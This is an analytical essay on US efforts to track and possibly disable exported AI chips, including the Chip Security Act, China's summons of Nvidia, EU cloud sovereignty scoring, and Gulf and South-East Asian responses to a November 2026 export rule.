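The US government can refuse to sell a country more chips, but it has no comparable control over the ones already there. In 2025 members of Congress began proposing ways to gain that control. The most ambitious plan came from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who had designed computer chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that Foster wanted regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips, to confirm that they were where their export licences allowed. The rules would also prevent chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed.

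Tracking alone is a form of observation. Foster's plan would also have made it a means of disablement, because a chip's location could help determine whether it was allowed to start.

### From a location check to a refusal to start

Foster had no finished design, and told Reuters he wanted to ask chip companies how they would implement one. A location check at start-up could work as follows:

1. Locate. A landmark server times the chip's signed reply and works out how far away the chip can be.
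2. Decide. The authoriser's computer compares the result with a list of places where the chip may operate.
3. Permit. If the chip passes, the authoriser signs a permission to start.
4. Start. The chip's firmware checks the signature, and the chip stays off without a valid one.

A tracking system would end with the comparison and send any mismatch to an official, who might open an investigation. The refusal to boot uses the same measurement but takes the official out of the process. If *x* is the chip's location and *P* is the set of permitted places, the rule is

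start only if *x* ∈ *P*.

The landmark server measures a chip's location, *x*, and a government chooses the list of permitted locations, *P*. The US government could therefore stop a country's chips from restarting by editing the list, even if the chips had never moved.

Measurement errors also become more serious under a boot rule. If the check wrongly fails one chip in 1,000, a tracking system produces about ten false alarms to investigate when an operator restarts a cluster of 10,000 chips. A boot rule would keep those chips off until somebody fixes the error, and an outage at the landmark server could leave all 10,000 off.

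A boot rule is still weaker than an expiring usage licence, because it does not affect a chip that is already running. If 1 per cent of a cluster's chips restart on a typical day, refusing all new permissions would leave 74 per cent running after 30 days and 40 per cent after 90. The operator could slow the decline by postponing maintenance, but any chips that lost power in an outage would need new permission to restart.

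Reuters quoted two other lawmakers, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi and the Republican John Moolenaar, who endorsed only location checks. Foster considered boot refusal technically harder than tracking. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that tracking would locate a chip only roughly, to the level of a country, but that even this would help export-control officials, who could not tell which exported chips deserved investigation.

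### The Chip Security Act as introduced

The bill that reached Congress that month would have required only tracking. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May. A week later, a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced a House version, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

Cotton's bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have location verification before export. Export licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user.

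The bill addressed disablement through a required study. Within a year of enactment, Commerce and the Defense Department were to assess further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods" and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Workload verification would extend observation from a chip's location to the work it does. Modifying a chip's functionality could mean slowing it or shutting it down, which is how the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interprets the phrase.

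If Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them within another two years, without another vote in Congress. A host state reading the bill in May 2025 could reasonably have concluded that its next chips would come with a location check and that chips bought three years later might also have an off-switch.

### The June 2026 text

Lawmakers then narrowed the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft dated 15 July 2025, added a clause about kill switches. The most recent full public text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the House bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered in June 2026. It does not mention workload verification or modifying a chip's functionality.

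| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Location verification on every covered chip | A way to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Accepted methods | Any kind of mechanism that verifies location | Site audits, attestations by reliable companies, timed pings, or others that Commerce accepts |
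| Disabling chips | Officials must study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Nothing directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing |
| Other mechanisms to study | Workload verification and "any other method" | Anti-tampering methods and "any other method" |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Central record of locations and users | Allowed | Allowed |

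A location check at start-up would geofence a chip, or confine it to a set area, so the new clause covers the step that would turn tracking into disablement. But the clause is weaker than some supporters have claimed. *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause only prevents the section from being read as an order to Commerce to require kill switches, and it does not prohibit Commerce from requiring them.

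The difference matters because officials would still study any other method of preventing unauthorised use, and could make it compulsory within two years of finishing the study. Another clause leaves Commerce's other export-control powers unchanged. A court might read the kill-switch clause as a sign that Congress did not want such a mechanism, but a host state's lawyers could not promise their government that it would.

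The definition of a "destination of concern" is also open-ended, covering countries under a US arms embargo and "any other country determined by the Secretary". In a tracking law, the definition determines which countries' chips the US government looks for. If a later law used the same definition to restrict which chips can boot, a single decision by a commerce secretary could prevent a country's chips from booting the next time they restart.

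A government that wants to own and run a cluster would also have fewer ways to comply than an American cloud company. Periodic attestations are an option only if an American company or its subsidiary keeps continuous control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. An Emirati ministry with its own building and staff would probably have to accept inspectors or pings instead. The amendment lets Commerce require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so an ally might get lighter checks than its neighbour.

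Inspections would keep the chips off foreign networks, but they would have to be intrusive to work. Rehman (2026), a self-described layperson, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits give a smuggler time to move chips in or out before the inspectors arrive. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, like those nuclear inspectors make. A defence ministry may well object more to an unannounced visit from a foreign inspector than to a ping.

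The amendment addresses some objections to observation. Commerce would have to explain how its rules apply in countries that restrict data exports, and give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it developed further mechanisms. The amendment gives host states no similar assurance about interruption. It contains no appeal for a foreign operator that Commerce wrongly suspects, and no promise of continued updates or spare parts during a dispute.

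### Status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The tracking site wtfvote.us records the vote as 42 to 0 (*Chip Security Act*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

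Supporters then looked to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July, Senate negotiators planned to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico.

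House and Senate leaders had already agreed to the plan, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. The Chip Security Act was therefore close to becoming law on 4 December, but the leaders had not yet released the defence bill's text. Faisal summarised the measure as a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the softer House amendment better than Cotton's original bill. Until the final wording is public, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure that it still includes the kill-switch clause.

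### The argument over tracking

Supporters first point to the scale of the smuggling, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts at 140,000 chips in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling occurs. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told Scott's committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips into China.

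The Fund argues that checks would help honest buyers because the United States, if it cannot track chips, has to restrict sales to every country that smugglers might use. Tracking would give it less reason to refuse trustworthy countries. Under both versions of the bill, officials would consider whether chips with security mechanisms could qualify for looser export controls, but neither version would require the United States to loosen them.

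The Fund distinguishes locating a chip from disabling it. A software update could add timed pings that locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km), and the chip would keep working normally even if the pings showed that it had moved. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, still plans to introduce a stricter one in the new year. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. A foreign government could reasonably see the location check as a first step towards that requirement.

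The Fund is less convincing on privacy. It writes that companies would keep location data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But both versions of the bill let Commerce keep a record of where every covered chip is and who uses it, and require companies to supply the information. The June amendment would also let Commerce demand a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is in order, once time for repairs has passed. A broken connection could therefore bring a ministry's data centre to the attention of American officials.

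The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposes the bill. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It also warned that rushed security features could damage global trust in American chips, according to the news report *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Some companies disagree, including GeoComply, a geolocation company that signed a letter backing the bill. GeoComply might gain business from a law that requires location checks.

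Later evidence has weakened the association's doubts about feasibility. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for the quotation. However, Nvidia decided later that month to require Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds, which supports his account.

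Foster's account concerns only the tracking measures in the Chip Security Act. It is not evidence that Nvidia could easily build a reliable way to stop its chips from booting, or that it would be willing to.

The association's warning about trust is harder to dismiss, since China had already made the proposals a reason to question Nvidia's chips.

### The summons of 31 July 2025

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with less computing power than its best products to comply with US export rules. The US government still stopped its sale in spring 2025, then reversed the decision that summer after heavy lobbying by Nvidia. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to discuss the chip.

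Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's notice. The CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for "tracking and location" features on exported chips and wrote that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in H20s sold in China, and to submit supporting material.

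The regulator mentioned observation and disablement in the same sentence, but it had stronger evidence for observation. Independent experts had told Reuters in May that the technology for tracking chips was largely available, and Foster thought much of it was already in Nvidia's products. But Foster had said that making chips refuse to boot would be more complex. American researchers had published several designs for off-switches, which still needed months or years of development. The notice did not name the experts behind the claim about "remote shutdown", and the regulator published no test showing either function in an H20.

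A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs estimates the likely fine for a company at no more than 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, which is trivial for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review was the greater danger. If the H20 failed the review, operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, could no longer buy it, and private companies might avoid it too.

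Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security published a more general warning about foreign chips, devices and software. It described manufacturers using hidden signals to turn on cameras and microphones or to collect data and send it back. The ministry presented these as examples of "remote control", although they are all examples of spying. Its main advice for secret work was to use Chinese chips and operating systems.

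Chinese officials had already become less receptive to the H20 for other reasons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly described the chip as a fourth-tier product whose sale could slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Geopolitechs reports that scepticism in China rose sharply afterwards. The Chinese commerce ministry denied that it had asked Washington to lift the ban.

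By January 2026, China had allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, which is considerably more powerful than the H20, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Reuters based its report on four people familiar with the matter. It called the decision a shift in position, as Beijing tried to balance its need for computing power against the growth of its own industry.

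Faisal reports that by December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, where sales of less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion the previous quarter. The US government still allowed H200 sales case by case. One of the bills accompanying the Chip Security Act would ban sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

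### Nvidia's reply

On the day of the summons, an Nvidia spokesperson told the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a Chinese newspaper, that the company's chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* made the case at more length, directing much of it at Washington, and argued that GPUs "do not and should not" have such functions.

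Nvidia's main argument against kill switches is that a hacker who stole the key could use it just as its rightful holder would. The company's GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as data centres. Nvidia compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The device gave the government access to encrypted messages through a store of keys, and researchers then found flaws that others could exploit.

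The comparison to the Clipper Chip fits a kill switch better than tracking. As the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies, the Clipper Chip required new hardware and exposed the content of messages, and timed pings do neither. But a central key that can stop many chips would be as attractive a target as the Clipper Chip's store of keys. A host state has more reason to worry about this than the vendor state does, because the host's services would fail if a thief used the key.

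Nvidia also rejected the argument that a GPU could reasonably have the same functions that phone owners like having to find or wipe a lost phone. It said those functions are optional software under the user's control, unlike a control built permanently into hardware. It compared a built-in switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

This answer conflates whether a control is in software or hardware with who can use it. The choice of software or hardware affects how easily someone can change the control later, but a host state cares about who can use it. A licence check delivered in a firmware update, as Petrie has proposed, would be software, yet the operator could not remove it. Nvidia's post rules out secret and hard-wired controls, but it does much less to reassure a government worried about an openly announced control in the next update.

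Nvidia now plans to require Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds, so the user's consent is also less simple than it was when the company wrote the post.

The post did not address Washington's power to ban exports. The H20 ban had just stopped new deliveries without any switch in the chip, and Nvidia could not promise that this would not happen again.

### Which complaint mattered more to Beijing?

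The wording of China's objection suggests more concern about observation than about disablement. The CAC's notice referred to tracking twice and to shutdown once. It relied on China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, and the state security ministry's examples a few days earlier were about spying. But the CAC's authority covers data and network security, so it would probably have described a fear of American leverage in those terms as well.

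Geopolitechs thought the American plans for location checks were the CAC's key reason for acting. The White House had endorsed the idea in its AI Action Plan only a week earlier, which supports the view that the regulator was reacting to actual US proposals. This does not separate the complaint about tracking from the complaint about disablement, because the debate in Washington had also covered chips that would refuse to boot, and Cotton's bill called for a study of changing how chips function.

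The main reason may have been industrial policy rather than either complaint. China wants its companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and a public security scare about an American chip helps. The case of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, makes this more plausible. The CAC opened a cybersecurity review of Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed it less than two months later, after which some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. The case began two years before the Chip Security Act, so Beijing did not need a tracking proposal to act against an American chip company.

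Industrial policy and fear of disablement are only partly competing explanations for China's objection, however. A government worried mainly about spying has fairly easy remedies, such as running the chips on an isolated network, but one worried about losing its supply needs another supplier. One would expect a state to support Huawei whether it feared being cut off or simply wanted a profitable chip industry.

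Trade bargaining could explain the timing of the summons, which came during a thaw in US-China talks. The summons had almost no downside for China and gave it something to concede later. The Micron ban had already brought the US commerce secretary and the Senate majority leader into direct negotiations. But a pure bargaining tactic should have ended in a visible exchange, such as China dropping the matter in return for a concession, and there is no public record of one.

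The H200 decision shows that China was willing to accept some risk. Like the H20, the H200 relies on firmware that only Nvidia can sign, and the CAC had published no finding that cleared the company. Buying a more powerful chip from the same supplier would have been reckless if Beijing had thought a hidden switch likely. Beijing may have thought the risk small, or acceptable for private companies that could move work to other computers.

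Limiting purchases to three large technology companies does not show which risk Beijing had in mind either. A state would keep foreign chips away from secret work if it feared spying and away from essential services if it feared a shutdown, but both policies would often exclude the same ministries and state companies. To tell the two motives apart, somebody would have to offer China a chip that foreigners could disable but not observe, or one they could observe but not disable, and see which it accepted, which nobody has done.

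The summons is therefore good evidence that a major government will object to remote shutdown specifically, but much weaker evidence that shutdown was its chief concern. China is also an unusual buyer because American controls target it. Location checks would expose smuggled chips that Chinese companies are using, and a boot rule would stop those chips from working. This gives Beijing an obvious reason to oppose both measures, but one it cannot easily state in public.

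### What proof could have satisfied the regulator?

The CAC asked for evidence that a function did not exist. One successful demonstration can show that a chip has a stop command, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every place where someone could have hidden one.

Testing a chip from outside cannot prove that it has no hidden way to be disabled. If a designer had hidden a stop command that responds only to a particular 128-bit number, there would be about 3.4 × 10³⁸ numbers to try. A laboratory trying a billion a second on each of 10,000 chips would need around 10¹⁸ years to get through them all. Running the chips on an isolated network for a year without trouble would rule out an expiry date within that year, but not a later one.

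Nvidia could have offered the regulator three stronger kinds of evidence:

- It could have let Chinese engineers read the H20's complete firmware code, compile it themselves and check that its fingerprint matched the one their chips report. This would exclude a switch in that version of the firmware, provided that the hardware reported the fingerprint honestly.
- The regulator could have taken apart chips chosen at random. If 1 per cent of a large shipment carried an extra circuit, a sample of 300 would miss all of them only about 5 per cent of the time. But the examiners would still have to recognise the circuit among billions of transistors.
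- Future H20s could have required a Chinese signature as well as Nvidia's on every firmware update. The regulator could then have refused an update that added a licence check, at the price of delaying security patches.

Each would have put Nvidia at a disadvantage, because it keeps most of its firmware secret and would have been showing it to a government that supports its competitors. The US government might have objected too. Nvidia publicly issued a denial and argued from good security practice, but it has not disclosed what it gave the CAC in private. A regulator that suspected Nvidia of acting under American pressure had little reason to believe the denial, since a company under such pressure would say the same thing.

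Chinese engineers could have guarded against observation without Nvidia's help by recording all data that left the building and blocking anything they did not recognise. A stop function is harder to guard against, because a timer inside the chip can trigger it without any message from outside.

Part of the CAC's concern was what American law might require in future. Its notice started from what American lawmakers were proposing, and even a complete inspection of the H20 in August 2025 could not have shown what Congress would require of Nvidia's chips in 2027. A binding American law against foreign-operated switches would have been more relevant evidence. The House redraft of 15 July, two weeks before the summons, moved some way towards this with its kill-switch clause, but because the clause only avoids requiring a switch rather than banning one, a later commerce secretary could still argue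 for one.

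## What European, Gulf and South-East Asian governments have asked for

European, Gulf and South-East Asian governments mostly want to keep buying American technology, and they argue about the terms. China's reaction is a poor guide to theirs, because American export controls target China directly. Governments in these three regions can complain publicly with few consequences, so their purchases, and the conditions they accept to make them, are better evidence of what they care about.

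On that evidence, these governments generally care more about continued supply than about foreign observation. The European Commission is a partial exception, because it has made protection from foreign law a condition of some of its purchases.

### Orders for data and orders to stop

A European ministry that rents computing power from an American company could lose control of its data or lose the service. The Cloud Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order a company under their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored in Frankfurt. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He added that no such transfer had ever happened.

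A government can order a company to stop serving a customer without involving the customer's data. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost his email after American sanctions, and Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in June 2026 within hours of a letter from the US government. In April 2025, Microsoft had already tried to calm European fears of a cut-off by promising to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It could not promise to win, or say what would happen to its customers during the case.

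### How the European Commission weighs access and dependence

The European Commission, the EU's executive, buys cloud services and has had to decide how much each of these risks matters. It scores suppliers using its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which has eight objectives. The European Commission (2026) has since explained these objectives in terms of 48 specific criteria. The technology blog dri.es reproduces each objective's weight. The last column of the table is an interpretation, based on whether an objective mainly concerns outsiders' access to data or reliance on outsiders to keep a service running.

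| Objective | Weight | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Dependence |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Access |
| Data and AI | 10% | Access |
| Operational | 15% | Dependence |
| Supply chain | 20% | Dependence |
| Technology | 15% | Dependence |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Both |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Neither |

Dependence accounts for 65 per cent of the score and access for 20 per cent. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, the European Commission defines strategic sovereignty in terms of stable ownership, influence over governance and alignment with EU priorities, but a foreign owner could use its influence to obtain data as well as to stop a service. Dependence would still outweigh access, by 50 per cent to 45, even if the strategic and security objectives both counted entirely as access.

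A supplier's score is

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ × (*s*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ),

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of objective *i*, *s*ᵢ the points the supplier earns on it and *m*ᵢ the maximum. Suppose one company earns full marks on the two access objectives but half marks on the four dependence objectives, and a rival does the reverse. If both earn full marks on everything else, the first scores 67.5 per cent and the rival 90. A cloud company that offered excellent privacy but relied heavily on foreign technology would therefore lose many points.

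But the weights matter only for companies that pass an earlier test. The Commission also gives suppliers a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL). SEAL-2 corresponds to data sovereignty, SEAL-3 to technological autonomy and SEAL-4 to full sovereignty. According to European Cloud (2026), bidders for a €180 million contract that the Commission put out to tender in 2025 had to reach a minimum level on all eight objectives, and a high score on one could not make up for missing the minimum on another.

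BlackBerry, which sells secure communications software, writes that several large providers failed this test before scoring began for the contracts awarded in April 2026. It says they failed because their exposure to foreign laws did not meet SEAL-2, even though their technology was strong. BlackBerry has a commercial interest in this account because it sells alternatives to those providers.

The minimum levels make access look more important than the scoring weights do. The Commission apparently required data sovereignty and gave extra credit for independence. Part of the reason may be that European companies can already offer a service under European law, while a buyer that demanded complete independence from foreign technology might have received very few bids. The supply-chain objective would be especially hard to meet in AI computing, since a French company with its own data centre in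 France would probably still depend on Nvidia for chips and signed firmware.

heise online's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* describes the attention to access by non-EU authorities as a direct response to the Cloud Act and similar laws. But a company that has to obey an American order for data generally has to obey American sanctions too, so legal exposure is not only an access problem. The exclusions do not show which of the two the Commission feared more, because excluding such a company protects it against both.

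### Customer-held keys and disconnected operation

American cloud companies sell different products for the two fears. Their answer to foreign access is to let the customer hold the encryption keys, which works roughly as follows:

1. The customer keeps a master key in a secure device in its own building.
2. The cloud company stores the customer's data in encrypted form, along with a data key that only the master key can unlock.
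3. When a program needs the data, the cloud service asks the customer's device to unlock the data key.
4. The customer can refuse, and the stored data then remain unreadable.

The company could supply only encrypted files if an American court ordered it to hand over what it stores. The protection is weaker while a program is running, because ordinary processors have to decrypt data to work on it. A customer can reduce that risk by combining its own keys with protected hardware such as Nvidia's or Intel's.

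None of this keeps the service running. The customer can use its key to stop the cloud company from reading its data, but the company can still close the account, which would leave a ministry without the computers it was using.

Disconnected operation is meant to protect customers from a cut-off. The cloud company installs its software, including the parts that check passwords and assign work, on machines in the customer's building. These machines do not need to contact the company, so an order to end the service would not immediately stop them. Microsoft announced external keys for its European customers in June 2025 and extended its range of disconnected products in February 2026. Google also sells a version of its cloud that runs without an outside connection.

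A government that buys only customer-held keys is probably worried about access to its data, since the keys don't prevent a shutdown. The motive for buying a disconnected system is less clear, because a machine that sends nothing abroad is much harder to spy on as well as harder to shut down remotely. Such a system costs more to run, and the customer usually has to bring in updates by hand. After a cut-off the updates would stop, and the system would slowly decline like any other unsupported cluster.

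For AI work, the customer also needs the chips and models on site. A disconnected system with a few dozen GPUs could run an open-weight model for a ministry's staff, but it could not replace the huge clusters that train new models. This limitation is more serious for governments that want to build national AI industries, such as those in the Gulf.

### What the Gulf states accepted

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the UAE's G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The approvals were conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which the department's short announcement did not spell out. The Emirati and Saudi governments were therefore willing to let their leading AI companies report to American officials in return for chips.

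The UAE had already accepted American operators and joint customer checks at the Abu Dhabi campus, and had agreed to weaken its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. Weakening its ties with China was arguably the biggest concession, because it made the UAE more dependent on the United States.

In July 2026 it gained its exemption from export licences, which is worth making concessions for only if uncertain supply is a real problem. The deal as a whole suggests that Emirati leaders minded American monitoring less than going without American chips.

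That does not mean they would accept monitoring everywhere. The American cloud companies at the campus will already know most of what an American official could learn there. But a government that has considered moving its military's data inside mountains would probably resist having to report to a foreign government on the machines that hold it, even if it considered the move more because of Iran's threats than for fear of American spying.

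Supply has since become less certain again. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule of November 2026 restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. Country Group D:4, which includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia, is one of them. If the July exemption still applies, it is now more valuable to the companies that have it, and the threat of withdrawing it is more powerful.

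### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule mainly targeted Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. Export controls stopped them from importing many of these chips, but *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reported that data centres in South-East Asia could legally sell computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, has now cast doubt on whether some earlier arrangements were legal. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions significant but contestable.

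BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies even though BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Two parts of it matter to host states.

A licence requirement applies to advanced chips shipped to, or within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent company is American, can qualify for an exclusion if the seller reports the transaction. A Malaysian company and an American one could therefore run neighbouring data centres with the same chips and customers, and only the Malaysian company would need a licence for its next delivery.

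The other part applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with.

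An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is then

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips.

That is far smaller than the clusters leading developers use. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The threshold would exempt a data centre that rents a few servers to a Chinese company, but it would cover most arrangements that would interest Alibaba or ByteDance.

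An operator that wants to stay on the right side of the rule has to do several things:

1. Trace the ownership of each customer to its ultimate parent company.
2. Add up the computing power it provides to all the customers from restricted countries.
3. Include any of its other data centres that share work and data as a single system.
4. Compare the total with the threshold, and seek a licence or reduce the service if it is too high.

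An operator that serves Chinese customers with 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Thailand would be under the threshold at each site. If the two sites formed one linked system, their combined 12.8 million TPP would exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to restricted customers from the rest.

Garekar reports that data centres in Singapore will have to check who directly and indirectly owns their customers, to rule out shell companies. Online retailers and social media companies have a narrow exemption, which could cover TikTok's local operations. In other cases, operators may have to collect more information about their customers than they previously wanted, and the US government may ask to see it.

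The operator could keep some of this information private to protect its business secrets. An auditor could sign a statement of each customer's ultimate parent, and the operator could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its restricted customers' total was below 12 million TPP without naming them. This would not help an operator whose total was above the threshold, or remove the licence requirement for the next shipment to Malaysia.

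The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. It covers later transfers within a country and some changes of use, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

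This is a way to influence the use of installed chips without touching them. If a Malaysian operator ignored the deadline, its Chinese customers could keep using its H100s, but the operator would risk losing its supply of new chips. The threat would work best on a company that planned to expand, while an operator with all the chips it wanted and no American business to lose would have much less reason to comply.

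The way the rule appeared gave foreign governments another reason to worry about supply. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". If BIS, the agency that foreign officials normally deal with, did not draft this rule, their usual contacts may be of limited help in predicting the next one.

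### How South-East Asian governments responded

Within hours, two Singaporean ministries responded in a joint statement that they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring with American officials how to "facilitate trusted access" for Singapore companies. The next day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips, and promised firm action against those that used the country to get around export controls (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

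CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026) reports Prime Minister Wong's view that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore only pass through on their way to other countries, and that Singapore could manage the effects of tighter rules. His willingness to facilitate checks was therefore not an admission that Singapore had a large problem. If he is right, allowing inspections of the chips that stay would be a fairly small concession, and might support Singapore's account of where the others go.

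By 18 November Singapore and the US had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation. He also thought the country could help set a standard for trusted AI data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026).

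Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 18 November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply with the new US restrictions on AI chips. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the government was also asking Washington to explain the rule and investigating alleged re-exports. It planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official word of the US requirements.

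Two weeks later Johari complained to parliament that Malaysia could not enforce chip rules without knowing who was importing the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he had asked the United States for a list of the importers. With the list, Malaysian officials could track shipments in a public registry and check that nobody sent the chips on to restricted markets.

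Malaysia complained that Americans knew more about chips in Malaysia than its own customs officers did, and it wanted the Americans to share the information. This is nearly the opposite of the usual objection to observation. Singapore's home affairs ministry made a similar complaint, saying that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help with its investigations into server sales, despite repeated requests.

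Malaysia also ordered the 117 projects not to host, rent capacity to or do business with Megaspeed International and six related companies. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region. The US put it on a trade blacklist in November over suspected diversion of Nvidia hardware to China, and Malaysia's order helped enforce that blacklist.

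The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that US companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. Anwar said that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. But he refused any condition that would stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and producing chips for their own markets.

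Those remarks concerned factories, so they are only indirect evidence about data centres, but they show a government giving way on what American companies may do while protecting its freedom to deal with others. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that by 6 December Anwar was calling the restrictions quite worrying but under control for now, and that ministers were to assess their impact.

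Reaction in Thailand was calmer. Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reports that the central bank expected only a limited effect, under certain conditions. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) raised a commercial concern, suggesting that the exclusion could give American cloud companies an advantage while other operators faced tighter controls and higher costs.

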